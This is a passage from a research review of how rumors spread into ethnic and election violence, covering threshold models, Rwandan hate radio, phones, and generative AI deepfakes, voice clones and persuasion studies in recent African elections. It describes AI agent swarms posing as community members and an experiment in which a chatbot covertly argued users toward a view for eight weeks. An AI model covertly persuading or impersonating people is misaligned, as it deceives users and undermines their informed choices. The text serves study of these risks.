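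Friendships affect whether people join a riot. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd is rioting, and 48 of 100 people are. If he counts everyone equally, he holds back. But if he knows 20 of them, 15 of those 20 are rioting, and he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the share rioting seems to him to be 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and he joins. Friendship can also stop a riot. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd where everybody would otherwise have rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

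Chance matters as well. If a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and 100 of them gather at random, there is a 37 percent chance that the crowd contains no instigator and a further 14 percent chance that it contains one instigator and nobody willing to go second. So more than half of such crowds produce one rioter or none. But if there are ten gatherings and each has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of at least one large riot is 65 percent. In this model, one rumor on election night is usually harmless, but rumors that bring people into the streets in ten neighborhoods are much more dangerous, even if none is especially persuasive.

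Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's article included no test against real events. They also doubt that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person becomes more likely to join as the number of rioters approaches the threshold. At one setting, somebody with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has about a 45 percent chance of joining at any given moment, so a riot can easily get past the gap that ended Granovetter's. With this small amount of randomness, the outcome depended less on the exact makeup of the crowd, and a crowd without an instigator could still start to riot. If they are right, one calm person can't be relied on to break the chain.

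Real riots are more scattered than a single crowd in a square. Granovetter cites a count of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days in the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles.

People's expectations about one another can also prevent violence. Basu, Dutta and Shekhar (2014), in *Ethnic Conflicts, Rumours and an Informed Agent*, model a community in which one person knows whether a rumor is true and always tells the truth about it. If that person can meet a large share of the population, as in a rural area, a false rumor is unlikely to cause conflict. Everyone who has met the informant knows the rumor is false and can guess that many of their neighbors know it too. A respected elder could do this in a village, but probably not in a city of a million.

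### What leaders add

The threshold model has no leaders. The political scientists Ravi Bhavnani, Michael Findley and James Kuklinski included them in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. They used it to study when a rumor that promotes violence survives in a population.

When the simulation had one ethnic group, such rumors sometimes died out and sometimes survived without any leader to promote them. They survived best when leaders held extreme beliefs and met their followers often. The researchers then added a rival group whose members had limited contact with the first. When leaders on one side kept advocating moderation, rumors spread little in either group. When leaders on both sides competed to sound tougher, rumors survived much more often in both.

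The finding about moderates is encouraging because it suggests that one side can calm the other without the other's cooperation. But the simulation measures whether a rumor survives, not whether it leads to violence. It also leaves out the possibility that leaders will be murdered or replaced for being too moderate. Other modelers have tried to represent a real place. CoMSES's *Modeling the Emergence of Riots* describes a prototype that combines rumor, ethnic stereotyping and social networks on a map of Kibera.

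### Horowitz, Brass and the question of who needs the rumor

Two political scientists disagree about what rumors do in riots. Donald Horowitz, in *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), compares riots in many countries and treats rumors as one of the triggers. The rumor is typically about an attack by the other group, such as a murder, a rape or poisoned water. It gives people who are already hostile a reason to act now, and lets those who are about to kill their neighbors feel that they are defending themselves.

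In *Theft of an Idol* (1997), Paul Brass attributes the same kind of event in northern India to organizers. He argues that some towns effectively have a standing system for producing riots. Certain people keep grievances alive in quiet periods, and others portray a scuffle or a theft as an attack on the whole community when a riot would be useful. A rumor helps them start the violence and justify it afterward. Brass distrusts the popular story that a rumor made a crowd lose control, because it hides the organizers' role.

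Horowitz and Brass both accept that organizers and rumors exist, but they disagree about what would happen without the rumor. If Horowitz is right, correcting a false story within an hour or two could stop a riot. Brass's view implies that the organizers would have another story by evening, so the time would be better spent identifying them.

Terry Ann Knopf, who studied rumors in American racial unrest, offers a third view. Knopf told CityLab (2015) that rumors are "not really a cause of racial violence" but a symptom of the underlying causes. On this view, rumors and riots occur together because the same conditions produce both, and correcting rumors would do little to prevent violence unless those conditions changed.

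Timing could help settle the argument. Brass has the better explanation for a riot if men collected petrol and chose targets before the rumor began to spread, and Horowitz has the better one if they began preparing after it arrived. It would also help to trace where a rumor started and to compare towns that heard the same rumor but differed in whether anyone there was organized to use it. Researchers would also need records of rumors that led to nothing, because without them nobody can tell whether one alarming rumor in three is followed by a riot or one in a thousand.

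The evidence so far supports neither man completely. Danning cites a study of Indonesia by Weeraratne, who found that campaigns by powerful people to scapegoat minorities led to anti-Chinese riots only where local conditions gave the message some force, so organizers apparently can't start a riot wherever they like. But Danning also cites Wilson, who traced religious and ethnic violence in Indonesia step by step and found that participants tended to pursue their own interests instead of responding to propaganda. That finding counts against Horowitz's view, since people who want loot or land need an opportunity more than a reason to be afraid.

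Riots also tend to recur in the same places, as *Is Ethnic Violence Self-Perpetuating?* (2025) notes of riots between Hindus and Muslims in India. Brass's standing networks would explain this, but so would lasting local conditions or the bitterness left by an earlier riot. The article tries to separate the last two explanations. In Kenya, intelligence officers had listed likely trouble spots before the 2007 result, which supports Brass's explanation, though they could have based the list on where the last clashes had been.

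### Radio in Rwanda

The best-measured case of media's effect on ethnic violence is the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about 100 days. The genocide was a state-led campaign during a civil war, far more organized than most electoral violence. But researchers could compare places that could hear radio propaganda with places that could not, which is rarely possible.

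Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) was a popular station founded in 1993 by Hutu extremists. Much of its inflammatory content consisted of claims that listeners could not easily check, such as reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels and allegations that local Tutsi were part of a conspiracy. After the Hutu president's plane was shot down on April 6, 1994, RTLM's broadcasters called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

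In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. A hill can block a village's radio signal, and whether a hill is in the way has nothing to do with how much the villagers hate their neighbors. He used engineering software to predict reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organized violence, mainly by militias, and 432,000 for attacks by ordinary civilians.

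Villages with full reception had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than villages with none. Few villages had close to full reception, and a more typical difference of one standard deviation was associated with 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions. Nationally, the difference came to about 51,000 additional perpetrators, or 10 percent of all those prosecuted.

Militia violence was also higher in villages within ten kilometers of others that could hear RTLM, but not in villages farther away. Of the extra militia members attributed to the station, 16,000 came from this effect on neighboring villages and 6,000 from reception in their own. Violence by ordinary civilians did not spread this way. Militia violence barely changed with small increases in coverage and then rose sharply beyond a certain level. This pattern is consistent with Granovetter's thresholds, though the margins of error are wide.

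Yanagizawa-Drott found that reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so access to radio alone does not explain the killing. Prosecutions are an imperfect count of killers, partly because some witnesses were murdered. But a separate household survey from 1999 and 2000 also showed more deaths among the children of surviving mothers where RTLM reception was good.

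*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, an earlier study by the political scientist Scott Straus, draws on different evidence and is more skeptical. It argues that the killing began early in places the station probably did not reach, and that most of it was over by mid-May, before the most extreme recorded broadcasts. Transcripts survive for 34 broadcasts, but only four definitely come from the worst weeks, so they are thin evidence of what listeners heard then. The tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten times, mostly around the capital, when an attack followed the naming of a person or place.

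Straus also surveyed 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators in 15 prisons in 2002. About 85 percent of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after being asked in person, often by an official or a group of violent men going from house to house. Prisoners have reasons to distort the truth, but blaming radio would have been an easy excuse, and few did so. The minority who said radio had incited them were more often leaders and had committed more violence.

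Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree about the power of the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west. Straus relies on a technician who testified that it was weaker than the 100-watt transmitter in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott uses data from the government broadcasting agency, which list it at 1,000 watts. If the agency is right, Straus underestimated how many people could listen.

Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, argues that reception at home is a poor measure of listening, because people in rural Africa carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell others what he had heard. Danning also reran Yanagizawa-Drott's model with and without radio reception as a variable. The model correctly predicted which of two villages had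 more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time with reception and 64.5 percent without it.

These objections do not refute the result. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the station's effect look smaller than it was. Danning suggests that terrain might have biased the estimate by influencing both where families lived and the signal the software predicted, but does not show that it did. The prediction test could miss a real effect, since a modest cause can add little to a forecast that depends mainly on other things. Danning also cites a more troubling finding by Nyseth Brehm, that radio coverage had no significant association with killing when the same data were grouped into larger districts.

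Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they first appear to. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face, much as Straus's prisoners described joining. Even by Yanagizawa-Drott's larger estimate of radio's effect, nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without the station. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, discussing an early version of the radio study, notes that such an estimate cannot disprove Straus's main point, that messages matter only within a wider context of violence. Straus kept his conclusion that radio's effects were "marginal and conditional" when the work reappeared as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

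### Mobile phones

Phones let people reply and agree on a place to meet. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into a grid of small squares and compared mobile coverage with records of violence. Danning reports that they found organized violence more likely where people had coverage, and that Bailard and Warren later found the same in separate studies of Africa.

Studies elsewhere have found the opposite. In Iraq, Shapiro and Weidmann found fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in areas with cellphone coverage, perhaps because residents could quietly report insurgents. Bergren and Bailard linked phones to less violence in Myanmar. Warren found less collective violence in African countries where more people owned radios. The effect may therefore depend on whether a technology gives everyone the same news or lets each group talk among itself.

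Phone coverage is also harder to treat as random than radio reception blocked by hills, because companies build masts where there are people, roads and money, and armed groups fight over the same places. The records of violence may be biased too, because journalists are more likely to hear about a killing if somebody nearby can call them. Weidmann later examined this problem by comparing news reports from Afghanistan with American military records.

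The phone studies also lack an equivalent of the Radio Rwanda test. Yanagizawa-Drott could compare two stations with different content, but a phone network carries death threats, appeals for calm and maize prices to the same villages. These studies suggest that phones can help people organize violence in some places, but they provide almost no evidence about rumors themselves, because none of them measures what people were saying.

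### Conditions that recur

The same four conditions keep appearing in this research: a sense of threat, an organization able to act, the endorsement of someone people trust, and police who are absent or take sides. The list comes mostly from places where people killed one another. Researchers seldom record rumors that fade without violence, so it isn't clear how often all four conditions are present and no violence follows.

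People need less proof to act on a rumor when it warns of an attack. A listener who doubts a rumor that officials altered the count can wait for a court to rule, but waiting may be fatal if the rumor is that armed men will arrive tonight. Danning summarizes an argument by de Figueiredo and Weingast that people may attack a group they only half suspect, because the consequences of wrongly trusting it are so severe. RTLM's broadcasters used this reasoning when they presented the killing of Tutsi as self-defense.

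Organized groups spread violence beyond the people who heard the rumor. Straus found that in rural Rwanda, local leaders and violent young men formed a core and then recruited others at markets, in bars and door to door. This would explain why radio reception in one village increased militia violence in the next but did not change violence by ordinary civilians there. In Granovetter's terms, an organized group supplies the first ten or twenty rioters at once, so the riot no longer depends on someone in the crowd being willing to go second.

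Endorsement matters most when it comes from someone with authority over the listener. In the Rwandan commune of Maraba, killing began almost two weeks after the president's death, but only one day after the new president visited. Within four days, most of the local Tutsi were dead. Radio reception there was poor, and the visit seems to have set off violence that broadcasts had not. Trusted people can also withhold their endorsement. Straus describes areas where moderate officials held off the violence until hardliners pushed them aside, and the genocide did not take place in Giti, a commune under government control.

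The police affect how risky it is to join in. Granovetter's thresholds depend partly on the risk of arrest, which falls as a crowd grows and is close to zero if no police are present. Horowitz argues that people inclined to violence look for signs that the authorities will not punish them. RTLM's listeners heard that the government would not protect the Tutsi, and killers who looted their victims' houses found that this was true. "The taxmen ignored us," one of them recalled. Police who openly favor one group may be worse than none, since that group's men can attack with little fear of arrest and the other group has a reason to arm itself. An effective force can reduce the violence even after the killing has started, as it did in the Tana Delta.

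## What does generative AI change about political rumors?

Generative AI changes the evidence that accompanies a political rumor more than it changes the rumor itself. In 2007, a false message claimed that William Ruto had died. Sending it cost the price of a text, so AI could hardly have made it cheaper, but the message came without a photograph of the body or a recording of a party colleague announcing the death. Anyone with a phone can now fake both in minutes. It is less clear how much fake evidence matters for violence, because frightened people often act on rumors that come with no evidence.

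### Cost and volume

In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. The New Orleans street magician who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reported.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan review every case that WIRED magazine had collected from elections held in 2024. They judged 39 of the 78 deceptive. They estimate that a forger could have made any of those 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor.

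Saving a few hundred dollars would make no real difference to a presidential campaign, but it might matter to a ward politician in rural Kenya, where many people earn less than that in a month. AI also removes the need to find an editor who will do the work and keep quiet about it.

Fact-checkers have found much more AI content since 2024. The Indian outlet BOOM did 97 checks of AI content in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025, a fifth of all its checks that year (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*). In Britain, Full Fact reported a "step change in volume" in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*. Alt News, another Indian outlet, checked only 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025, ten of which involved political parties.

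The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) pools the work of fact-checkers across Europe. In October 2025, 12 percent of their articles dealt with AI content, a record at the time (EDMO, 2025). The share was 17 percent in February 2026 (EDMO, 2026) and 15 percent in June, when EDMO (2026) attributed the latest increase partly to fake fan videos from the football World Cup.

These figures show AI taking a larger share of what fact-checkers handle, but they don't show a flood of AI content. The European fact-checkers counted 210 AI items in October, 211 in February and 210 in June. AI's share rose between October and February because they published fewer articles about everything else. Judging by BOOM's percentages, its checks of non-AI content fell from nearly 1,190 in 2024 to about 850 in 2025. AI may be replacing older kinds of fake, or a fixed number of staff may be spending more of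 their time on it. BOOM also classed 78 of its 219 AI items as "slop", mass-produced filler such as a video of a 120-foot snake at a religious festival. None of these counts measures how many people saw or believed an item, and a voice note in a Kalenjin family's messaging group is unlikely to reach any of these organizations.

### Realism

By late 2026, consumer tools can turn a sentence into a photograph or a short video with sound. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025) cites research showing that most people cannot tell AI-made text, audio and images from the real thing. But its own findings suggest that political propagandists often have no use for that realism.

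Researchers interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who counter propaganda. In India, just after the 2024 general election, they also spoke to influencers and consultants who make political content. Those who counter propaganda had expected deepfakes attacking candidates but saw relatively few. Much of the AI content flattered politicians, and many Indian creators made it obvious that their content was AI-generated to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav deliberately made one picture "more cartoony" and thought that people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real".

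In Bangladesh, too, most false content in the February 2026 election was made without AI. *2026 election misinformation trends*, by Raso, reports that nine fact-checking organizations debunked 1,185 false political items around the vote, nearly half of them about the election itself, and that AI had produced or altered about 12 percent of those. An opinion article in the Dhaka Tribune puts AI's share at 16 percent, behind claims with no source material (31 percent), old or out-of-context material (24 percent) and fake news graphics (21 percent). Kapoor and Narayanan had found cheapfakes more than 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh in 2024. Raso's figure implies about seven non-AI items for each AI one, so AI's share has grown, if the two counts are at all comparable.

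Cheapfakes and AI-generated media can be used to support the same kind of rumor. BOOM checked several false reports of attacks on Hindus in Bangladesh. One used an AI-generated video of a young man begging for his life, and another used real footage of an injured woman from West Bengal, in India.

AI has one advantage over the cheapfake, which is that it can produce a clip to fit a particular rumor. Someone who recycles footage has to find a clip that looks right, and a journalist may find the original. Someone who wants to show a particular church on fire, an hour after people start asking about it, will seldom have a suitable clip but can generate one from a photograph of the building. People who know the church can walk over and look, so the fake would do more harm in the next town or in a diaspora group abroad.

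### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning tool needs less than a minute of recorded speech, and every national politician has hours of it online. Voices matter more in Africa than the attention to video suggests, because radio was still the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025. A forged voice can also fake the endorsement of a person with authority over the listener, which earlier violence seems to have depended on.

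There is little evidence on whether AI-generated rumors are effective. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the fake Biden call had much effect, since it relied on people believing that the president had phoned them personally, and an impersonator could have recorded it anyway. A fake "leaked" recording is more plausible, because politicians do have private conversations. Even so, a voice note is easier to ignore than armed men at the door, and most of the Rwandan prisoners Straus surveyed had joined the killing after someone asked them face to face.

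The risk of being identified seems to deter people from cloning voices more than price does. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer clones from ElevenLabs, a popular service, after it began charging. The fee was only $1 a month, but paying it tied the user to an identifiable account. People with some technical skill can avoid being identified this way by running free models on their own computers.

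### Languages and audiences

AI translation helps outsiders more than locals. Shrivastav, who comes from northern India, could work anywhere in the country because his local staff used ChatGPT to turn their reports into broken but legible English. In Taiwan, fact-checkers had long recognized influence operations by mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, and AI helps propagandists avoid those mistakes. The people who wrote Kenya's text messages in 2007 did not have to overcome a language barrier because they were writing to their own neighbors.

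AI models still perform worse in most African languages than in English. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) argues that this weakness hampers both automated propaganda and automated moderation. A moderation program that correctly translates "madoadoa" as "spots" may miss a call to expel people. Propagandists can mix languages or ask a local speaker to correct their text, but a platform can't easily have local speakers check millions of posts, so the weakness probably favors propagandists.

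AI also makes it easy to give each audience its own version of a message. Daepp and colleagues describe Indian videos whose makers adjusted the pictures to the viewers' caste and occupation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that research on such tailoring mostly finds modest effects. It mentions one exception that may matter for ethnic politics, an earlier experiment in which only tailored messages clearly shifted opinions on an immigration policy, while almost any message shifted opinions on a less divisive subject. These studies tested arguments about policy, and nobody seems to have tested whether tailored rumors, such as telling each of two villages that the other is arming, work better than one story for everybody.

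### Accounts that act together

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warned of groups of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, which would pose as members of a community and adapt to its reactions. The paper on Africa, from October 2026, makes the idea more precise. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reserve the word "swarm" for several agents that keep lasting identities or roles, coordinate, learn from the response and divide the work among themselves. They place influence operations on four levels:

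1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People run many fake personas, each with its own character.
3. Agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less human direction.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which AI supplies volume and translation while local people supply trusted accounts and knowledge of local politics. Ethiopia's government already organizes a "media army" and relies on paid activists and influencers, and it could combine both with AI in this way.

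There is some evidence for effects at the lower levels. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a real consensus in posts varied by AI than in copied-and-pasted posts. An Indian influencer told them that varied captions also kept fact-checkers from noticing a paid campaign. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

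False consensus is the strongest link between swarms and riots. In Granovetter's model, people join a riot once they think enough others have. A few hundred accounts saying that "our boys" are already on the road might persuade someone hesitating at home. But many people would want to see others on the road before joining them, and only 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues argue that those online include the journalists, teachers and religious leaders from whom everybody else hears the news. Listeners who hear a claim on a radio phone-in can't tell that it came from fake accounts. This is plausible but hypothetical. Mali and Ethiopia, the two countries they study in detail, have the conditions for it but have not yet provided an example.

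### Does supply or demand set the limit?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the worry about AI misunderstands why false stories spread. People look for stories that fit their view of the world, and partisans who want such stories already have plenty. Additional stories compete for the same attention, reach few people who do not already agree, and rarely convince them, however good the forgery. People who do agree will accept a crude one. AI also makes fakes cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and distribution has always been the harder part.

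They add that such warnings have a poor record. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, and the release of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 brought similar warnings, but the predicted waves of misinformation did not arrive. PolitiFact quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive the false claims about immigrants eating pets, one of the biggest ethnic rumors of the 2024 American campaign. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results.

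Later counts only partly weaken this case. The share of BOOM's fact-checks that involved AI more than doubled in 2025, but Muslims were the main target of false stories for the fifth year running, which suggests that demand for such stories had not changed.

The claim that AI also makes disinformation easier to spread is weaker. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make it in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* but offer little proof. Their source for the example of AI-altered audio raising ethnic tension in Kenya's 2022 election is a news article about misinformation over academic qualifications. Daepp and colleagues have better evidence on distribution. Their interviewees described a gray market in which campaigns pay for reach by hiring influencers, buying posts from content farms and messaging voters directly on encrypted apps.

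The interviews by Daepp and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the shortage of deepfakes. Domestic creators were held back by fear of prosecution, fear for their reputations, and the difficulty of inventing something plausible. Anonymous troll groups and operators abroad have less to fear. The hostile deepfakes that did appear mostly came in short, fast-moving periods, such as border clashes and the media blackouts before a vote, when rumors are most dangerous. The interviews are limited because they included no creators in Taiwan and the fieldwork ended in mid-2024.

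Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument best fits close, polarized races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well, so that demand is already saturated. Kenya's national politics may fit that description. The Tana Delta did not, because its residents lacked basic news of the next village. Shibutani traced rumor to this kind of shortage. People who want news and can't get it will accept a new supply, although a plain text message may satisfy them as well as a deepfake would.

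The argument is also about votes. If false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them, they will change few votes. This is much less reassuring about violence, because people who already fear and resent the other side are the most likely to attack it.

### Changing minds

AI now persuades better than skilled people in written arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people decided how much of a £1 bonus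 to give to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had been coached by then. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Most of the effect faded, with a shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months.

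These people had agreed to talk politics with a stranger for about 14 minutes. Velez and colleagues tested political persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

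The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a broader index of attitudes showed a small effect. The chatbot found an opening to make its argument in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the argument. Low exposure does not fully explain the weak effect, since users whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Some users also noticed the persuasion, and the group as a whole became less willing to recommend the chatbot.

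So a company that secretly biases its chatbot may gain little. An election-night rumor is different because people are already talking about the vote, so no one has to slip the subject into a conversation about something else.

### Moving people to act

People's opinions and actions can change independently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Talking to the models raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

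The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions differed from those that won the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Further analysis suggested this was because opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. If the same holds for rumors, AI could matter most by getting people who already believe a rumor to act on it.

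But signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and carries no danger. None of these experiments measured willingness to join violence, and their results are hard to extend to it. The participants decided alone at a screen, whereas a man deciding whether to join an attack watches what others do. He has probably heard the rumor from a relative or neighbor, and it reports an event instead of arguing for a policy. The participants were also British and American volunteers, most of whom had no reason to fear their neighbors. No ethics committee would let researchers send false warnings of an attack to people who had such a reason.

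Another problem is that persuasion experiments estimate the average shift across a group, but an attack on a village may take only 20 men from a town of 10,000, or 0.2 percent. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the margin of error around the 1-point shift ranged from -1.6 to 3.7 points. An effect large enough to produce those 20 men would be far too small to detect.

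## What has AI-generated content done in recent African elections?

Nobody seems to have traced a killing in an African election to AI-generated content. Party supporters, marketing firms and governments have all produced such content, mostly to flatter or ridicule politicians, and only a few of the known examples played on ethnic or racial hostility. But these elections have been a limited test of the risk, because Kenya and Nigeria, where false election stories draw most on ethnicity, last held general elections in August 2022 and February 2023, before most people could easily fake a voice or a video. The four other countries discussed here have all voted since, but in Tanzania, Uganda and Ethiopia the opposition had little chance of winning.

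### Where false stories use ethnicity

*Testing the fault lines* (Finlay, Makena et al., 2024) compared samples of fabricated social media content from recent elections in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal. The fabrications exploited ethnic and religious tensions more in Kenya and Nigeria than in the other two countries. In South Africa, most attacked the integrity of the vote. In every country except Senegal, the false claims mainly concerned two rival candidates or parties, even when others had a serious chance of winning.

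People made these fakes convincing in two main ways. Some attached supposed evidence, such as a genuine photograph or video from another event. Others used someone else's identity by copying a broadcaster's logo or impersonating a politician. Copied media logos were more common in Kenya, where the media students the researchers questioned also trusted the media more. Deepfake voice recordings were especially hard to verify.

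Kenya and Nigeria probably stood out because their parties depend more on ethnic and religious blocs, so a fake that insults a community can also help a candidate. Distrust of electoral bodies doesn't explain the difference. Finlay and colleagues cite surveys in which 76 percent of Nigerians said they had little or no trust in theirs, but only 53 percent of Kenyans did, a smaller share than in South Africa or Senegal. The samples cover only part of what circulated, so they can't show how common ethnic fakes were.

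### Nigeria, 2023 and after

Nigeria's best-known case is a recording that appeared hours before the presidential vote in February 2023. In it, Atiku Abubakar, the main opposition party's candidate, seemed to discuss plans to rig the election. According to *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections*, published by the Nigerian fact-checking organization Dubawa, the recording spread quickly and appealed to people who already expected rigging. Forensic analysts later heard mismatched voices, unnatural pauses and altered backgrounds, and concluded that somebody had pieced it together from earlier speeches.

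It isn't certain that Nigeria's most prominent election deepfake involved AI. Dubawa calls the recording a deepfake, but if its maker only cut up real speeches, it was a cheapfake that a sound editor could have produced without AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring, 2025), a study for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes what is probably the same item as a video. The recording was about rigging, not ethnicity, and nobody has identified its maker or linked it to any violence.

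Many of the other fakes promoted a candidate. Videos showed Elon Musk, Donald Trump and film actors endorsing Peter Obi, a candidate with a large following among young people. Hannah Ajakaiye, who investigated the videos, thought they were too poorly made to be the campaign's work and that Obi's followers had made them "trying to prove a point". A more damaging video seemed to show the governor of Borno State buying voter cards from people in camps for the displaced. The "cards" were aid vouchers, and the video appears to have been made without AI. A celebrity shared it and demanded that the electoral commission act.

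The Nigerian fake most likely to set neighbors against each other appeared in June 2025, long before the campaign for the 2027 elections. Gunmen had just killed more than 100 people overnight in Yelwata, in Benue State, where farmers and cattle herders have a long history of conflict. A few days later, a video made to look like a television bulletin showed soldiers guarding cattle there, and a newsreader said the army put cows before human lives. A woman from Yelwata saw it on Facebook, and by the time she sent it to an acquaintance who checks such claims, it had spread from WhatsApp to Telegram. The outlet PRNigeria found that it was a deepfake.

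Viewers would know which ethnic group the soldiers were supposedly protecting without being told, because most herders in the area are Fulani and most farmers are not. The video portrayed the army as taking sides, and it followed a real massacre, much as the revenge attacks in Naivasha in 2008 followed true accounts from the Rift Valley. Dubawa reports no revenge attack afterward, but the video is the clearest African example so far of synthetic content that matches the pattern of earlier ethnic violence.

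In another case, the ethnic hostility came from the audience. On July 10, 2025, the day Obi denied ever meeting Sani Abacha, Nigeria's military ruler in the 1990s, an X account posted a picture of the two men having tea. Within about a week, the picture and a follow-up video had about 134,000 views. Fact-checkers found that the content was AI-generated. A similar image showed President Bola Tinubu at the table with Abacha. The picture had nothing to do with ethnicity, but one of Obi's supporters blamed Atiku's followers for it, and another user replied with a slur against an entire ethnic group. A moderator who examined only the image would have missed this hostility.

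After former president Muhammadu Buhari died on July 13, a TikTok user posted a video of Tinubu gasping for breath in a hospital bed. This false report came with pictures, unlike the 2007 text message about William Ruto, but it was easy to disprove because Tinubu took part in Buhari's burial ceremonies. A rumor about the death of a village chief or a local candidate would be harder to disprove this way, since no television crew would film the person alive.

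Fake videos of Donald Trump remain popular. In one, he appears to threaten to withdraw American aid unless Nigeria releases Nnamdi Kanu, who campaigns for a separate state in the mostly Igbo southeast. Another, about immigration rules, had 871,000 views on X. Dubawa presents these videos as a sign of foreign interference but doesn't identify a foreign maker, and someone in Nigeria could have made them on a phone.

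### South Africa, 2024

The closest thing to a count of AI-generated election content comes from South Africa. For the May 2024 election, the nonprofit Media Monitoring Africa ran Real411, a website where people could report suspicious election content. Allen and Nehring write that seven of about 250 complaints, or less than 3 percent, concerned AI content.

The most widely shared item was a fake video of Trump endorsing uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the new party of former president Jacob Zuma. It started on TikTok and moved to X, where Zuma's daughter, who has a large following, shared it. The fact-checking organization Africa Check used a reverse image search on screenshots to trace the footage to a 2017 NBC interview. A similar video, made from a 2009 interview, showed the rapper Eminem endorsing the far-left Economic Freedom Fighters.

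Most people who shared these videos already belonged to the parties' online communities, and interest rose and fell quickly. Neither video seems likely to have caused a fight, because supporters wanted the endorsement to be true and opponents had no reason to fear it.

On May 18, 2024, less than two weeks before South Africa's election, an influencer who opposed independence for the Western Cape province posted an AI-generated image that seemed to show white Afrikaner nationalists using violence in a land dispute. Allen and Nehring believe its maker meant to stir up racial division. They thought the image looked highly stylized but that some viewers might mistake it for a photograph. They report no violence resulting from it.

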